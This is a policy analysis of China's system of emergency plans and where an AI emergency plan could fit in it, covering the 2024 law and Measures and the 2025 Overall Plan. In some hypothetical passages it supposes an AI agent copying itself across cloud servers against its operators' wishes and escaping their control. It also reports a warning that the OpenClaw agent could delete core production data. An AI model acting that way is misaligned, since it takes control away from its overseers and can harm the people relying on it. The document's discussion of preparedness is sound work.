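# Where an AI emergency plan would fit in China's system of emergency plans

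## What are China's emergency plans, and how do the levels fit together?

An emergency plan (应急预案) in China is a document that sets out in advance who does what in a sudden event, such as a flood, an explosion, an epidemic or a large data leak. Every level of government writes such plans, from the State Council (the central government's cabinet) down to townships. So do ministries, companies, schools and village committees. *Knowledge model for emergency response based on contingency planning system of China* (Ni, Rong and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at more than 5.5 million.

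China's earliest emergency plans each dealt with a single hazard. By the mid-1990s, central bodies had plans for destructive earthquakes and nuclear accidents, and nuclear power companies had plans for their own plants. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the central leadership decided to build a general system of plans from the top down, according to the Shenzhen market regulator's explanation of the *Guide to Digitalising Emergency Plans* (《应急预案数字化指南》解读).

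Three documents now govern China's system of emergency plans. The first is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law* (中华人民共和国突发事件应对法, 2024), in force in its revised form since 1 November 2024. Under Article 26, the State Council writes a national overall plan and organises the writing of national plans for particular types of event, while central departments and local governments write their own. Article 28 leaves the procedure for making these plans to the State Council, whose General Office had already issued the second document, the *Measures for the Management of Emergency Plans* (突发事件应急预案管理办法, 2024), or 2024 Measures, in January 2024. The third is the *National Overall Emergency Plan* (国家突发事件总体应急预案), or 2025 Overall Plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published on 25 February 2025. It mentions AI security once,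 in a list of things for officials to monitor.

The 2024 Measures replaced a 2013 version under the same title, mostly because the institutions had changed. In 2018 the Party leadership reorganised emergency management and moved the job of coordinating plans from the State Council's General Office to a new Ministry of Emergency Management (MEM). A ministry official also conceded that some plans were not very practical or usable, in an interview explaining the Measures that the Xuancheng petitions bureau reposted (《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读, 2024). The Central Committee and the State Council gave no reasons when they annulled the 2005 overall plan, but it must also have been out of date. It was older than even the first *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), and when the State Council explained to legislators why that law needed revising (关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明, 2021), the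 first problem it listed was a leadership and management system that no longer fitted the reorganised government.

The law covers four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public-security events (社会安全事件). The last category includes terrorism, mass unrest and financial shocks. Officials grade events in the first three categories by harm and reach as especially serious, serious, relatively serious or ordinary, and grade public-security events under separate rules. The 2025 Overall Plan classifies cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents.

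### Who runs the system

The MEM coordinates the plans and the databases that hold them, checks that the plans fit together, and has the authority to interpret the 2024 Measures. The State Council, in its *14th Five-Year Plan for the National Emergency System* (“十四五”国家应急体系规划, 2021), credited the creation of the ministry with stronger management of the whole emergency process. The MEM's own operations cover natural disasters and work-safety accidents, but the 2025 Overall Plan assigns major public-security events to the Ministry of Public Security, health emergencies to the National Health Commission, and pollution to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment.

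The plan makes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, responsible for coordinating the response to cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents. It uses the CAC's Party name, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, but the two are the same institution. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and much of the technology industry, has a narrower role. It works with the broadcasting regulator to build emergency communications networks and make the public network harder to knock out. Like the CAC and some two dozen other bodies, it must also maintain specialist response teams in its own sector.

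### The types of plan

The 2024 Measures first divide plans into those written by governments and their departments and those written by companies, public institutions, social organisations and village or residents' committees. An overall plan (总体应急预案) sets out a government's general arrangements for all kinds of emergency, from prevention to rebuilding, and every other government plan at that level falls under it.

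Below the overall plan, the most important distinction for AI is between special plans and departmental plans. A special plan (专项应急预案) belongs to a government as a whole and involves the duties of several departments. One of them, the lead department, drafts the plan and coordinates the response. The National Nuclear Emergency Plan is a special plan. A departmental plan (部门应急预案) belongs to a single department and covers its own sector, such as MIIT's 2017 plan for cybersecurity incidents on the public internet. Either kind can also be written for a task instead of a type of event, such as keeping communications or energy supplies going in a crisis or protecting a piece of critical infrastructure.

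A unit plan (单位应急预案) is an emergency plan that a company or institution writes for itself. It names the people responsible for the response and covers hazard monitoring, reporting, response measures, evacuation and available resources. Large corporate groups may build their own system of plans. The China National Petroleum Corporation's *General Rules for Drafting Emergency Plans* (应急预案编制通则) provided for overall and special plans inside the company as early as 2005. Firms with a single, minor hazard may use a shorter format.

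| Type | Who writes it | Purpose | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | A government, at any level | General arrangement for all emergencies | 2025 Overall Plan |
| Special plan | The lead department, for its government | One or several types of event, or an important task, involving several departments | National Nuclear Emergency Plan |
| Departmental plan | One department | Emergencies and tasks in its own sector | MIIT's 2017 plan for public internet cybersecurity incidents |
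| Unit plan | A company, institution or other organisation | Its own hazards and first response | Plans under the rules of the China National Petroleum Corporation |

The law requires only some companies to have a specific plan. Article 36 covers mines, metal smelters, building firms and anyone who makes, moves, stores or uses dangerous materials, and Article 37 adds the operators of public transport and crowded places. AI developers are on neither list, so any duty for them to write a plan has to come from elsewhere. Article 35 applies to every organisation in the country, including AI developers, but it requires a safety management system and regular hazard assessment rather than a plan.

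A few other kinds of plan cut across the categories in the table. Neighbouring governments may write a joint plan for events that cross their boundary, such as a flood along a shared river, to settle how they exchange information and connect their chains of command. Hosts of major events write plans for them. The 2024 Measures also introduced plans for very large disasters (巨灾应急预案), which the 2013 text lacked. The MEM official in the Xuancheng interview said these plans are meant for extreme, low-probability, high-risk situations outside normal experience. Central departments and the governments of the largest cities may write one based on a risk assessment for their sector or region. The article does not limit these plans to natural hazards, so a department could in principle write one for a technological catastrophe, though it would not be required to.

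Working documents rank below the plans. An emergency handbook (应急工作手册) contains procedures, lists of teams and equipment, and the names and telephone numbers of people to call. An action plan (行动方案) is for a rescue or support team with a particular task, and covers how the team assembles, moves and works with others. The MEM official presented the inclusion of these documents in the system as new in 2024, although the 2013 measures already had an article on handbooks. The documents matter more than their rank suggests, because a plan can assign a responsibility correctly without telling the duty officer whom to call.

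### From the national plan to the town plan

A province does not simply copy the national plan with the names changed. Article 10 of the 2024 Measures gives special and departmental plans a different content at each level:

- A national plan deals mainly with principles, the command structure, the standards for grading events and warnings, the response levels and what officials must report. It governs action by central bodies and gives guidance to everyone below.
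- A provincial plan turns the response levels into actions. It also covers monitoring, teams and supplies, and what the province's cities and counties have to do.
- A city or county plan is the operational one. Risk control, first reports, self-rescue and mutual aid, control of the site and the detailed workflow all belong here.

Below that, townships and villages have short plans in whatever format suits them, mostly about passing on warnings and moving people out of danger.

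Under the 2025 Overall Plan, the severity of an event determines which level takes command. The province normally directs the response to especially serious and serious events, the city to relatively serious ones and the county to ordinary ones. A higher level steps in when the lower one cannot cope, and the central authorities can set up a national command body if they see the need. This arrangement assumes that an event happens in a particular place, so it suits a burst dam better than the failure of an online service with users in every province. When an event crosses boundaries, the affected regions respond jointly or the level of government above them all takes command.

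A lower plan must agree with those above it. Article 26 of the Emergency Response Law requires local authorities to base their plans partly on those of higher governments and their departments. The government of Huinan, a town in Shanghai, wrote its *Overall Emergency Plan* (惠南镇突发事件总体应急预案, 2023) to carry out the plans of both Pudong district and the city. Before a draft is approved, reviewers must check that it meets the requirements of higher plans and connects with related ones. A major change in a higher plan is a ground for revising those below it. Operators of nuclear installations, as well as governments at all levels, must draw up nuclear emergency plans "fully in keeping with" the national one, according to the official white paper in Beijing Review's *Full Text of White Paper on Nuclear Emergency Response*.

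The check for consistency with higher-level plans comes at the drafting stage. After that, the issuing authority only files the plan with a higher authority for the record. Neither the law nor the 2024 Measures has a clause voiding a lower-level plan that conflicts with a higher one. If a city's plan diverges from the province's, someone has to notice and revise it.

### Can a plan create new duties?

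In principle, a plan only arranges duties and powers that already exist in law. Article 28 of the Emergency Response Law ties the content of plans to that law and other legislation, and under Article 41 of the 2024 Measures, laws, regulations and rules prevail wherever they provide otherwise. The 2024 Measures are a document of the State Council's General Office, not a formal administrative regulation. The Ministry of Emergency Management's *Measures for the Management of Emergency Plans for Work Safety Accidents* (生产安全事故应急预案管理办法, 2019) look similar but have a firmer legal status. The State Administration of Work Safety issued them by formal order in 2016, and the Ministry amended them by another in 2019, so they are a departmental rule, which is a recognised form of legislation.

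Plans are still fairly binding within the state, and the 2024 revision of the law made them more so. Article 72 now requires a government handling an emergency to follow emergency plans as well as laws, regulations and rules. The corresponding article of the 2007 law didn't mention plans. An official who ignores the plan therefore fails to meet a legal requirement, and the law provides for disciplinary action against officials who don't respond as prescribed. The 2025 Overall Plan also holds accountable those who never wrote a required plan or never held an exercise.

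Companies, by contrast, are bound in a crisis by orders. A command body can issue decisions and orders with the same force as those of the government that set it up (Article 20), organisations in the affected area must obey them (Article 78), and disobedience with serious consequences brings an administrative penalty (Article 98). If officials wanted to suspend an online service during an event they had classed as an accident, their power to do so would come from Article 73, which lets a government restrict the use of equipment and halt business activity that could make the harm worse. The plan would settle in advance which office gives that order, and at which response level.

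*On the Nature and Force of Emergency Plans* (论应急预案的性质和效力, 2009), by the legal scholar Lin Hongchao, examined the national and provincial plans of the time and found that, in practice, they had created many new legal norms to fill gaps in legislation and had in effect become part of emergency law. Lin proposed turning plans above a certain level into formal regulations or rules. The study is old and does not show that today's plans do the same, though officials have a reason to use plans this way, since a plan is quicker to issue than a law.

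Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission issued measures on incidents in public information systems that let the commission requisition network equipment and software in a serious incident, and obliged the owners to cooperate. Ye Bifeng (2011), in an analysis of rules that copy or elaborate statutes (规则抄袭或细化的法解释学分析), argued that the commission could not give itself this power. Ye reads the Constitution as allowing requisition only under a statute, so no rule or lesser document from a department can create the power. The textbook *Introduction to Emergency Law* (应急法导论) broadly agrees that only bodies with law-making power can make emergency norms, though it would let officials who act without clear legal authority seek approval afterwards.

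Ye also argued that the 2007 law gave departments no such power, because the more specific Article 52, which named only governments, took precedence over Article 12, which mentioned departments. That changed only with the 2024 law, whose Article 76, the successor to Article 52, names government departments alongside governments. A plan that required AI developers to keep a shutdown procedure, or to report a dangerous model failure within an hour, would likewise need a law, regulation or rule behind it before officials could safely punish a company for ignoring it.

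## How is a plan drafted, approved, exercised and revised?

The 2024 Measures cover every stage of an emergency plan, from the decision to write it to its replacement, but they set few deadlines. No article limits how long officials may spend drafting or approving a plan. The first fixed time limit, 20 working days, starts only when the plan is issued.

### Getting onto the work programme

A national plan normally begins as an entry in a programme of plans to write or revise. Under Article 18, the MEM and other departments draw up this programme and carry it out once the State Council has approved it. Local emergency management departments do the same for their areas, concentrating on the most frequent events and the main local risks. The local government approves the programme, and the emergency management department one level up gets a copy.

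An individual department may also make a programme for its own sector, and Article 18 only requires it to send a copy to the emergency management department at its level. The CAC could therefore schedule a departmental plan for AI incidents without asking the State Council first, while a special plan would normally have to go on the MEM's programme. Article 18 doesn't forbid officials from writing a plan that isn't on a programme. It also directs them to adjust programmes in line with development plans and the practical needs of emergency response, so a serious AI incident could presumably lead them to schedule a plan sooner.

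On 9 March 2026, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau (2026) told the city's departments in its *Notice on Starting a New Round of Emergency Plan Revision* (关于开展本市新一轮应急预案修订工作的通知) that work on the year's national revision programme had fully started. The notice does not list the national plans involved. Shanghai gave its lead departments until the end of March to review every city special plan more than two years old, and in principle until the end of the year to finish the revisions.

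The State Council has also issued a plan for the whole emergency system for 2026–2030. Xinhua (2026), in *State Council Issues the 15th Five-Year Plan for a Modern Emergency System* (国务院印发《现代化应急体系建设“十五五”规划》), reported 17 major projects and a shift towards prevention. Xinhua's summary mainly covers work safety and natural disasters, and does not mention AI as a hazard. The five-year plan therefore does not appear to prioritise an AI emergency plan, although the MEM's programme may still include one.

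### What the drafters have to do first

Under Article 19, the emergency management department drafts its government's overall plan, and the lead department for a special plan drafts that plan. Under Article 20, the drafting body can set up a working group if it needs one, headed by one of its own officials. The group includes people from other departments and organisations, experts, and people who have handled emergencies. Engineers from AI companies could join as experts or as members from other organisations, but people who have handled an AI emergency would be harder to find.

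Article 21 requires a risk assessment, a resource survey and an analysis of past cases before drafting begins. In the risk assessment, drafters identify what could happen, including any knock-on disasters, and estimate how severe and widespread the harm would be.

The resource survey lists the local rescue teams, equipment and sites that responders could use, things they could adapt, help they could request from partner regions, and the backup arrangements of important infrastructure. If necessary, the drafters also survey what local organisations and residents hold. In an AI emergency, the scarce resource might be a spare system that a hospital could switch to, or engineers who can roll back a model. Private companies would own or employ many of these, so a survey of only the government's resources would miss them.

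For the case analysis, drafters reconstruct how typical events developed, what damage they did and how the response went. A county on a flood plain has decades of such cases, but drafters of an AI plan would have very few. Article 21 lets drafters construct a scenario where necessary, which could make up for the lack of cases. The MEM official in the Xuancheng interview listed scenario-based drafting among the innovations of the 2024 text, and presented the preparatory work in general as a remedy for plans that were hard to use. But a scenario's quality depends on its assumptions, and drafters would have trouble judging it with so few real AI emergencies for comparison.

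Article 10 requires drafters to reach agreement with other governments, departments and organisations before a special or departmental plan gives those bodies tasks. Article 22 requires them to ask in writing for the views of any outside organisation whose duties the plan involves. Government drafters must also consult widely, have experts examine the draft, and make it fit with related plans, including those for national defence mobilisation.

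The rules on public consultation are weaker. Article 28 of the Emergency Response Law requires government drafters to listen to departments, organisations, experts and people from all parts of society. But the 2024 Measures require them to seek public comments only "when necessary", and neither text requires them to publish a draft. Outside researchers might therefore not see an AI plan until it is in force.

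### Three routes to approval

The drafters send the approving body their draft, a record of the comments they received and an explanation of how they wrote it (Article 23). Under Article 24, the reviewers check that the plan is legal, consistent with higher-level plans and complete, and that its measures are specific, concise and workable. They also check whether the command structure, division of duties and response levels make sense, and whether the parties agree. A disagreement between two departments over which one leads on AI would come up at this stage, if it had not already stopped the draft.

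After that, the route depends on the kind of plan. Under Article 25, the national overall plan goes to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The table compares the three kinds of plan that matter most for AI.

| | National special plan | National departmental plan | Unit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before approval | The MEM checks the fit with other plans | Article 25 requires no check by the MEM | Depends on local and sector rules |
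| Approval | State Council | A meeting of the department | The organisation's head signs it; local or sector rules may add a step |
| Issued in the name of | The State Council's General Office or a command body | The department, sometimes jointly with others | The organisation |
| Filing | Article 26 sets no route | With the State Council, through the MEM | Depends on the type of organisation |
| Publication within 20 working days | To the public | To the public | To its own staff and to others whom an event might affect |

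The MEM's check on special plans is one of the main changes of 2024. According to the official in the Xuancheng interview, the revision added it so that plans from different levels, departments and regions would fit together better. The check gives the MEM a say in every national special plan, even on subjects where it has no technical expertise, but the State Council still decides. Local special plans follow the same pattern. In Shanghai, the lead department must attach the emergency management bureau's written opinion when it sends a draft to the city government.

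A departmental plan is quicker to produce because one department can finish it alone, but the other departments have agreed only to the tasks settled during drafting. Article 25 partly addresses this. The department can issue the plan jointly with others whose duties it affects, or, if necessary, the State Council's General Office can forward it. A forwarded plan is still a departmental plan, though the rest of the government presumably takes it more seriously.

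Either the government or one of its departments can approve a plan for a very large disaster, and officials then manage it like a special or departmental plan. A central department that wrote a plan for an AI catastrophe could therefore approve it without going to the State Council.

### Filing, publication and secrecy

The body that approved a plan must file the final text and the drafters' explanation within 20 working days of the plan's issue (Article 26). A local overall plan goes to the government one level up, and a local special plan goes to the lead department one level up. A departmental plan goes to the department's own government. The emergency management department receives overall and departmental plans on the government's behalf. The 2024 Measures base this arrangement on the filing of regulations with justice departments, according to the Xuancheng interview.

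Article 26 sets out detailed filing routes for centrally owned companies but none for private ones, which include many of China's leading AI developers. Article 27 leaves private companies' plans to filing systems that central departments and provincial governments are supposed to set up.

The time limit for publication is also 20 working days. Governments and departments publish their plans to the public, while a company only has to disclose its plan internally and to other organisations and areas that might be affected (Article 28). For a chemical plant, these are mostly its neighbours. An AI company whose model is used in thousands of other firms' products would find them much harder to identify, and the article contains no test for who counts as affected.

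Some plans are never published in full. Article 41 leaves plans that genuinely need secrecy to separate rules, and Article 23 lets drafters prepare an abridged version for publication, which they submit for approval with the full text. The 2025 Overall Plan was published with a line describing the text as the plan's main contents, so even that text may be incomplete. The lack of a published AI plan therefore doesn't prove that none exists, though a plan that many departments and companies had to follow would be hard to keep entirely secret.

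### Exercises

Article 32 requires an exercise of special and departmental plans at least once every three years. Every body that writes a plan, including a company, must have a system for exercising it, but the article sets no fixed interval for overall plans or unit plans.

The article also requires certain governments and organisations to hold exercises suited to their hazards, again without setting a frequency. They include governments in areas prone to natural disasters, operators of important infrastructure and utilities, mines, building firms, handlers of dangerous goods, public transport operators, hospitals and schools. The list does not mention AI developers, though a developer might count as an operator of important infrastructure if officials chose to treat its systems that way.

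Article 32 leaves the form of the exercise open, so a tabletop discussion once every three years would seem to satisfy it. The 2025 Overall Plan requires national command bodies or the lead drafting departments to schedule exercises and hold them regularly, but it does not shorten the three-year interval.

Article 33 requires the organiser of each exercise to evaluate it. The evaluation covers how the exercise went, whether the plan was practical, how well command and coordination worked, how the responders performed and whether the equipment was suitable. It should include suggestions for improving the plan and related preparations. The MEM official in the Xuancheng interview said the new provisions were meant to deal with exercises that were not realistic or effective enough.

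However, most organisers will evaluate their own exercises. The 2024 Measures encourage but do not require them to hire a professional third party, and emergency management departments may assess lower governments' exercises as they see fit. On paper, lack of money should be less of an excuse than before, because Article 38 requires governments and organisations to name the staff responsible and to budget for the whole cycle, including exercises.

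### Review and revision

Article 34 sets a review interval only for local governments and their departments, which should, in principle, review their plans every three years. Central departments and companies must also have a system of regular reviews, but they can choose the timing. A national AI plan would therefore have no fixed review interval, although it would have a fixed minimum frequency for exercises.

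A review need not lead to a revision. That duty comes from Article 35, which requires the body responsible to revise a plan promptly in any of six situations:

- The relevant provisions of laws, regulations, rules, standards or higher plans have changed in a major way.
- The command body or its duties have undergone a major reorganisation.
- The risk has changed in a major way.
- Important emergency resources have changed in a major way.
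- A real response or an exercise has exposed problems that call for major adjustments.
- The body that made the plan thinks for some other reason that it should revise it.

Article 28 of the Emergency Response Law requires government bodies to revise their plans promptly in response to practical needs, changing circumstances and problems found in exercises. This duty has a firmer basis than the three-year intervals, which appear only in the 2024 Measures.

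Under Article 36, a plan must go through drafting, approval, filing and publication again if a revision changes its command structure, response procedures, main response measures or criteria for grading events. Officials may simplify the procedure for other revisions. Article 37 lets anyone, including companies and private citizens, suggest a revision to the body that drafted the plan. An AI company that noticed an outdated reporting threshold could write to the lead department, but the article does not require the department to reply.

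### Who answers for a missing plan

Section 5.6 of the 2025 Overall Plan holds people accountable for failing to write, rehearse or revise plans "as required". It names no penalty and refers instead to "relevant regulations". Because of the words "as required", nobody breaks this provision by not writing an AI plan as long as no rule demands one. Once a department had issued such a plan, however, it could be held accountable for failing to revise or rehearse it.

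The law gives the provision little direct support. Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law lists nine kinds of misconduct for which officials face disciplinary action, but it does not list failing to have a plan or rehearse it. A higher authority can still order a government or department to correct any failure to carry out its legal duties. Local leaders may have more to fear from the Party, because section 5.6 also makes their handling of emergencies part of the supervision of Party and government officials.

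Article 96 allows authorities to fine companies 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to one million yuan in especially grave cases, and to suspend their business or revoke their permits. All four offences require actual harm, such as a relatively serious event that followed a failure to take the required precautions. A company would not be fined under this article merely for having no plan, though the absence might count against it after an accident. Where another law imposes a heavier penalty, that penalty applies.

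### How a sector regulator can demand more

The general rules are a minimum, and a ministry can go well beyond them. On 31 July 2024, six months after the General Office issued the 2024 Measures, the Ministry of Transport (2024) reissued its *Measures for the Management of Emergency Exercises for Urban Rail Transit Operations* (城市轨道交通运营突发事件应急演练管理办法), which apply to metros and other city rail lines. The reissued measures require exercises far more often than once every three years.

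| Who holds the exercise | What they exercise | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| City rail regulator, with police, fire, health and emergency departments | Government plans, in a live exercise | Once a year |
| Regulators of a line that crosses city boundaries | Joint live exercise | Once every three years |
| Rail operator | Its comprehensive plan, in a live exercise | Once every six months |
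| Rail operator | Its special plans | One exercise every six months, and each plan once every three years |
| Operators with interchanging lines in the same city | Joint live exercise | Once a year |
| Each work team | All the on-site procedures that concern it | Once a year |

At least 70% of the exercises in an operator's annual schedule must be live. The ministry also encourages surprise exercises, in which staff do not know the time, place or subject beforehand, and exercises that combine several incidents at different sites.

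The rules also require an operator's special plans to cover derailments, flooding, signal failures, fires, sudden crowds and cybersecurity incidents, among other things. On-site procedures sit below these plans and are specific to particular jobs, so a driver practises evacuating passengers and a power dispatcher practises handling a large blackout. The ministry is planning national exercise centres, with their own track and simulation systems, for accidents too destructive to stage on a working line.

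Operators of fully automatic lines must hold exercises, in addition to any scheduled ones, when the links between systems or the control modes change. An AI regulator could write a similar rule for companies that replace the model behind a critical service or give it new powers to act by itself.

The Ministry of Transport also requires evaluators to work independently and organisers to share the evaluation report with participants. If an exercise shows that the response mechanism, working standards or operating procedures are defective, the regulator and the operator have three months to amend the plans and rules concerned. Operators submit a summary of the year's exercises, and regulators inspect the records for exercises that operators skipped, staged for show or faked. An operator caught doing this faces only an order to correct the problem and a mark against it in its assessment.

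These requirements did not need a new law. The rail measures are an administrative normative document, which ranks below a formal departmental rule, but they build on existing duties. The ministry cites the Work Safety Law and a national special plan for urban rail, among other texts, and the Emergency Response Law already obliges public transport operators to have specific plans. The CAC or MIIT could copy the timetable and the three-month deadline fairly easily, but the agencies would have less to build on unless AI developers had a similar duty to have a plan.

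### Is three years too slow for AI?

A department could exercise its AI plan soon after issuing it, do nothing with it for almost three years and still comply with Article 32. In that time, AI companies would have replaced their main models several times. The capabilities that worried the drafters might be common by then, and the plan might not cover the most dangerous ones.

Much of a plan sets out who commands, who reports to whom and who can order a shutdown, and a new AI model does not change that. Holding exercises and reviews every three years is also only the minimum requirement. When the risk changes in a major way, Article 35 requires a prompt revision, regardless of the date of the last exercise or review.

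The risk trigger answers the objection on paper, but it may not work in practice, because the 2024 Measures don't define a major change or specifically assign anyone to look for one. In most cases, the body that wrote the plan will have to decide whether it is out of date. The AI security monitoring in the 2025 Overall Plan could supply the evidence, but the Overall Plan links monitoring to warnings and response measures, and bases revisions on real emergencies and exercises. Local authorities must also assess the previous year's events annually, which would catch an AI failure that had already caused an emergency but miss a new capability that hadn't yet caused one.

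The trigger also applies only to existing plans. A sharp rise in AI risk could oblige the CAC to revise a cybersecurity plan, if that plan covered the risk, but it would not oblige anyone to write a separate AI plan. To create one, officials would have to go through the work programme.

Experience with the other triggers suggests that revising a plan "promptly" can take a long time. Phoenix's Chongqing site (2026), in *Chongqing Issues Its Overall Emergency Plan* (《重庆市突发事件总体应急预案》出台), reported in June 2026 that the city had adopted a new overall plan and annulled the 2007 decision that put the old one into effect. The 2024 Measures were in force for only the last two of those nineteen years, so most of the delay predates them. But a major change in a higher-level plan is also a trigger, and Chongqing's new plan came out about 16 months after the national one. Shanghai's districts have until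 December 2026, 22 months after the national plan came out, to finish revising their overall plans.

The rules on plans changed no faster. The MEM, created in 2018, began revising the 2013 measures only in 2021, and the State Council released the new text on 7 February 2024, according to the government's English summary, *China revises contingency measures for the administration of unexpected events* (2024). These are all general documents that many bodies had to agree on. A department could probably amend its own narrow AI plan much faster, but the pace for a special plan involving several departments would be closer to that of these general documents.

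Drafters can avoid some of the delay by choosing what goes into the plan. Contact lists and technical instructions can go in an emergency handbook, for which the 2024 Measures prescribe no approval procedure. Changing the grading criteria, however, means repeating the full procedure. Criteria based on harm, such as the number of people who lose an essential service, would probably last for years, but officials might have to revise criteria based on model size or a particular capability soon after issuing the plan.

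A regulator could also treat the release of a much more capable model as a possible major change in risk, and require the lead department and the developer to check their plans within a month. Article 40 of the 2024 Measures lets central departments, local governments and large corporate groups write their own implementing rules for managing plans, so the CAC or MIIT could set such a deadline for its own sector without waiting for the State Council to amend the Measures.

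## What does the 2025 National Overall Emergency Plan say about AI?

The published text of the 2025 Overall Plan mentions "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) once, in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. The section requires local authorities and central departments to improve their monitoring networks, and lists what they should watch. The list covers, in order, weather, water, earthquakes, oceans, space objects, dangerous sites, critical infrastructure, traffic, the movement of people, infectious diseases, plant pests, food and drug safety, unusual financial movements and network data security. "AI security" (人工智能安全) is the last item before "etc."

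This monitoring is meant to catch early signs of anything that could set off an emergency, and to propose warnings and countermeasures. The drafters therefore evidently thought that AI could cause or contribute to an emergency, but they did not say what kind. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and the plan does not define the phrase, so it could cover a stolen model, a wave of deepfakes or a system that escapes its operators' control.

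### Where AI is missing

Section 1.3 lists the main types of emergency in each of the four legal categories. The list includes cybersecurity, network data security and information security events, but not AI. Section 2.1 assigns those three types to the CAC and names no body for AI. The table compares AI with some of the other items.

| Item | On the monitoring list? | Named as a type of emergency? | Coordinating central body |
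|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Yes | Yes, as natural disasters | MEM |
| Infectious diseases | Yes | Yes, as public health events | National Health Commission |
| Unusual financial movements | Yes | Yes, as financial events under public security | Ministry of Public Security, for major events |
| Network data security | Yes | Yes, as accidents | CAC |
| Cybersecurity and information security | Not by name | Yes, as accidents | CAC |
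| Space objects | Yes | No | None named |
| Movement of people | Yes | No | None named |
| AI security | Yes | No | None named |

Being on the monitoring list doesn't make something a class of emergency. The list includes the movement of people, for example, which is not a disaster in itself. Officials presumably watch it because they need to know where crowds are and how many people a flood or an epidemic might reach.

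The plan could still cover AI incidents, even though section 1.3 omits AI. The list of accidents begins with "mainly includes" and ends with "etc.", so officials could treat an AI failure as an accident without amending the plan. They could also classify an incident by the harm it did. If someone used AI to design a pathogen and released it, the outbreak would be a public health event, and a market crash caused by trading systems would be a financial one. The drafters may have assumed that the CAC's three types already covered most AI incidents, since the CAC also regulates generative AI, but nothing in the text confirms this or rules it out.

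### Two stronger readings

Some researchers and commentators have read much more into the passage. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that "China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, by which the paper means events that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Their main evidence is the list in section 3.2.1, which they describe as covering areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention".

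The Chinese text is weaker than that. The items on the list are subjects for "comprehensive monitoring" (综合监测). "Mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防), in which ordinary residents help to spot hazards, appears in the next clause, which is about combining it with professional monitoring. The word "incidents" is also an addition. Section 3.2.1 has only "AI security", although section 1.3 attaches the word for an event (事件) to the three cyber types. Being on the same list doesn't imply similar severity, since the list includes both earthquakes and plant pests.

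The list does support the more modest claim that China's leaders have put AI into the same national monitoring system as earthquakes and epidemics because they think it could lead to emergencies. This is notable in a general plan for the whole country. But the evidence that Chinese officials are thinking of catastrophes comes mostly from other documents, some of which Zhang and colleagues also cite.

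*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, went further and described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. It relied on the same list and on national guidelines that set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. The guidelines are presumably those that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued for generative AI services in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, these sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They are guidance for companies that provide AI services and don't settle which ministry takes command, so adding them to one item on a monitoring list doesn't produce a national crisis plan.

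The Strategist also recommended that the Australian government make AI incidents an explicit category in its crisis framework and write a dedicated plan for them. China does not appear to meet this standard, since its Overall Plan has no such category and neither publication cites a dedicated Chinese plan. The Strategist warned that Australia, which intends to handle AI incidents within its existing framework, could fall back on arrangements for cyber incidents, and China's published arrangements carry much the same risk.

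It is reasonable to worry that officials who treated some AI emergencies as ordinary cyber incidents might call in the wrong people and follow the wrong procedure. Australia defines cyber incidents by their effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon need not affect any of these, and a model that copies itself against its operator's wishes may do harm without anyone breaking into a system.

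An unpublished Chinese AI plan could exist, but that possibility is no evidence for the stronger reading.

### What would follow from the monitoring?

Suppose a provincial monitoring team finds an AI agent, a program that can act on its own over many steps, copying itself from one cloud server to another. Under section 3.2.1, the team would analyse the signs and propose a warning. Formal warnings have four levels, from blue to red, and the government may respond to one with precautions such as suspending business activity. But section 3.2.2 provides these warnings only for natural disasters, accidents and public health events, so officials would first have to decide they were dealing with a likely accident. They would also need criteria for choosing a level, which the plan leaves to the State Council or a department the Council designates.

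If the agent then began to do harm, some duties would apply whatever officials called the event. Under section 3.3.1, the organisation involved must act at once to contain the situation and report truthfully to the local authorities. Officials must immediately report anything that could develop into a serious or especially serious event, even if it does not yet meet the grading criteria.

The plan provides for four levels of national response, but section 3.3.2 leaves the conditions and procedures for activating them to special and departmental plans. Without an AI plan, officials would have to borrow the conditions from another plan, probably one for cybersecurity, or improvise.

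The Overall Plan gives them some room to do so. The central leadership can set up a new national command body, and section 3.3.2 requires officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are low-probability but high-risk. Losing control of a powerful AI system would fit that description well. However, a higher response level brings in more senior people but doesn't specify which servers to disconnect or who has the technical means to do it.

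Chinese agencies already monitor AI to some extent through cybersecurity channels. In early 2026, many technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhang and colleagues write that in February MIIT warned, through its vulnerability database, of unauthorised operations and malicious takeovers. In March, the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators also restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that agencies can notice a new AI risk and act on it within weeks without a dedicated AI plan.

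### The Politburo and the white paper

On 25 April 2025, two months after the Overall Plan was published, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told its members to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of the speech was about developing AI, including chips, basic software and uses in industry.

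The sentence carries great political weight because it is an instruction from the head of the Party. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* notes in its introduction to the speech that study sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important. But the published summary includes no deadline, responsible department or mention of an emergency plan. The instruction also makes The Strategist's reading harder to accept, because Xi would have had less reason to ask for an emergency response system in April if the Overall Plan had already given China an AI crisis plan in February.

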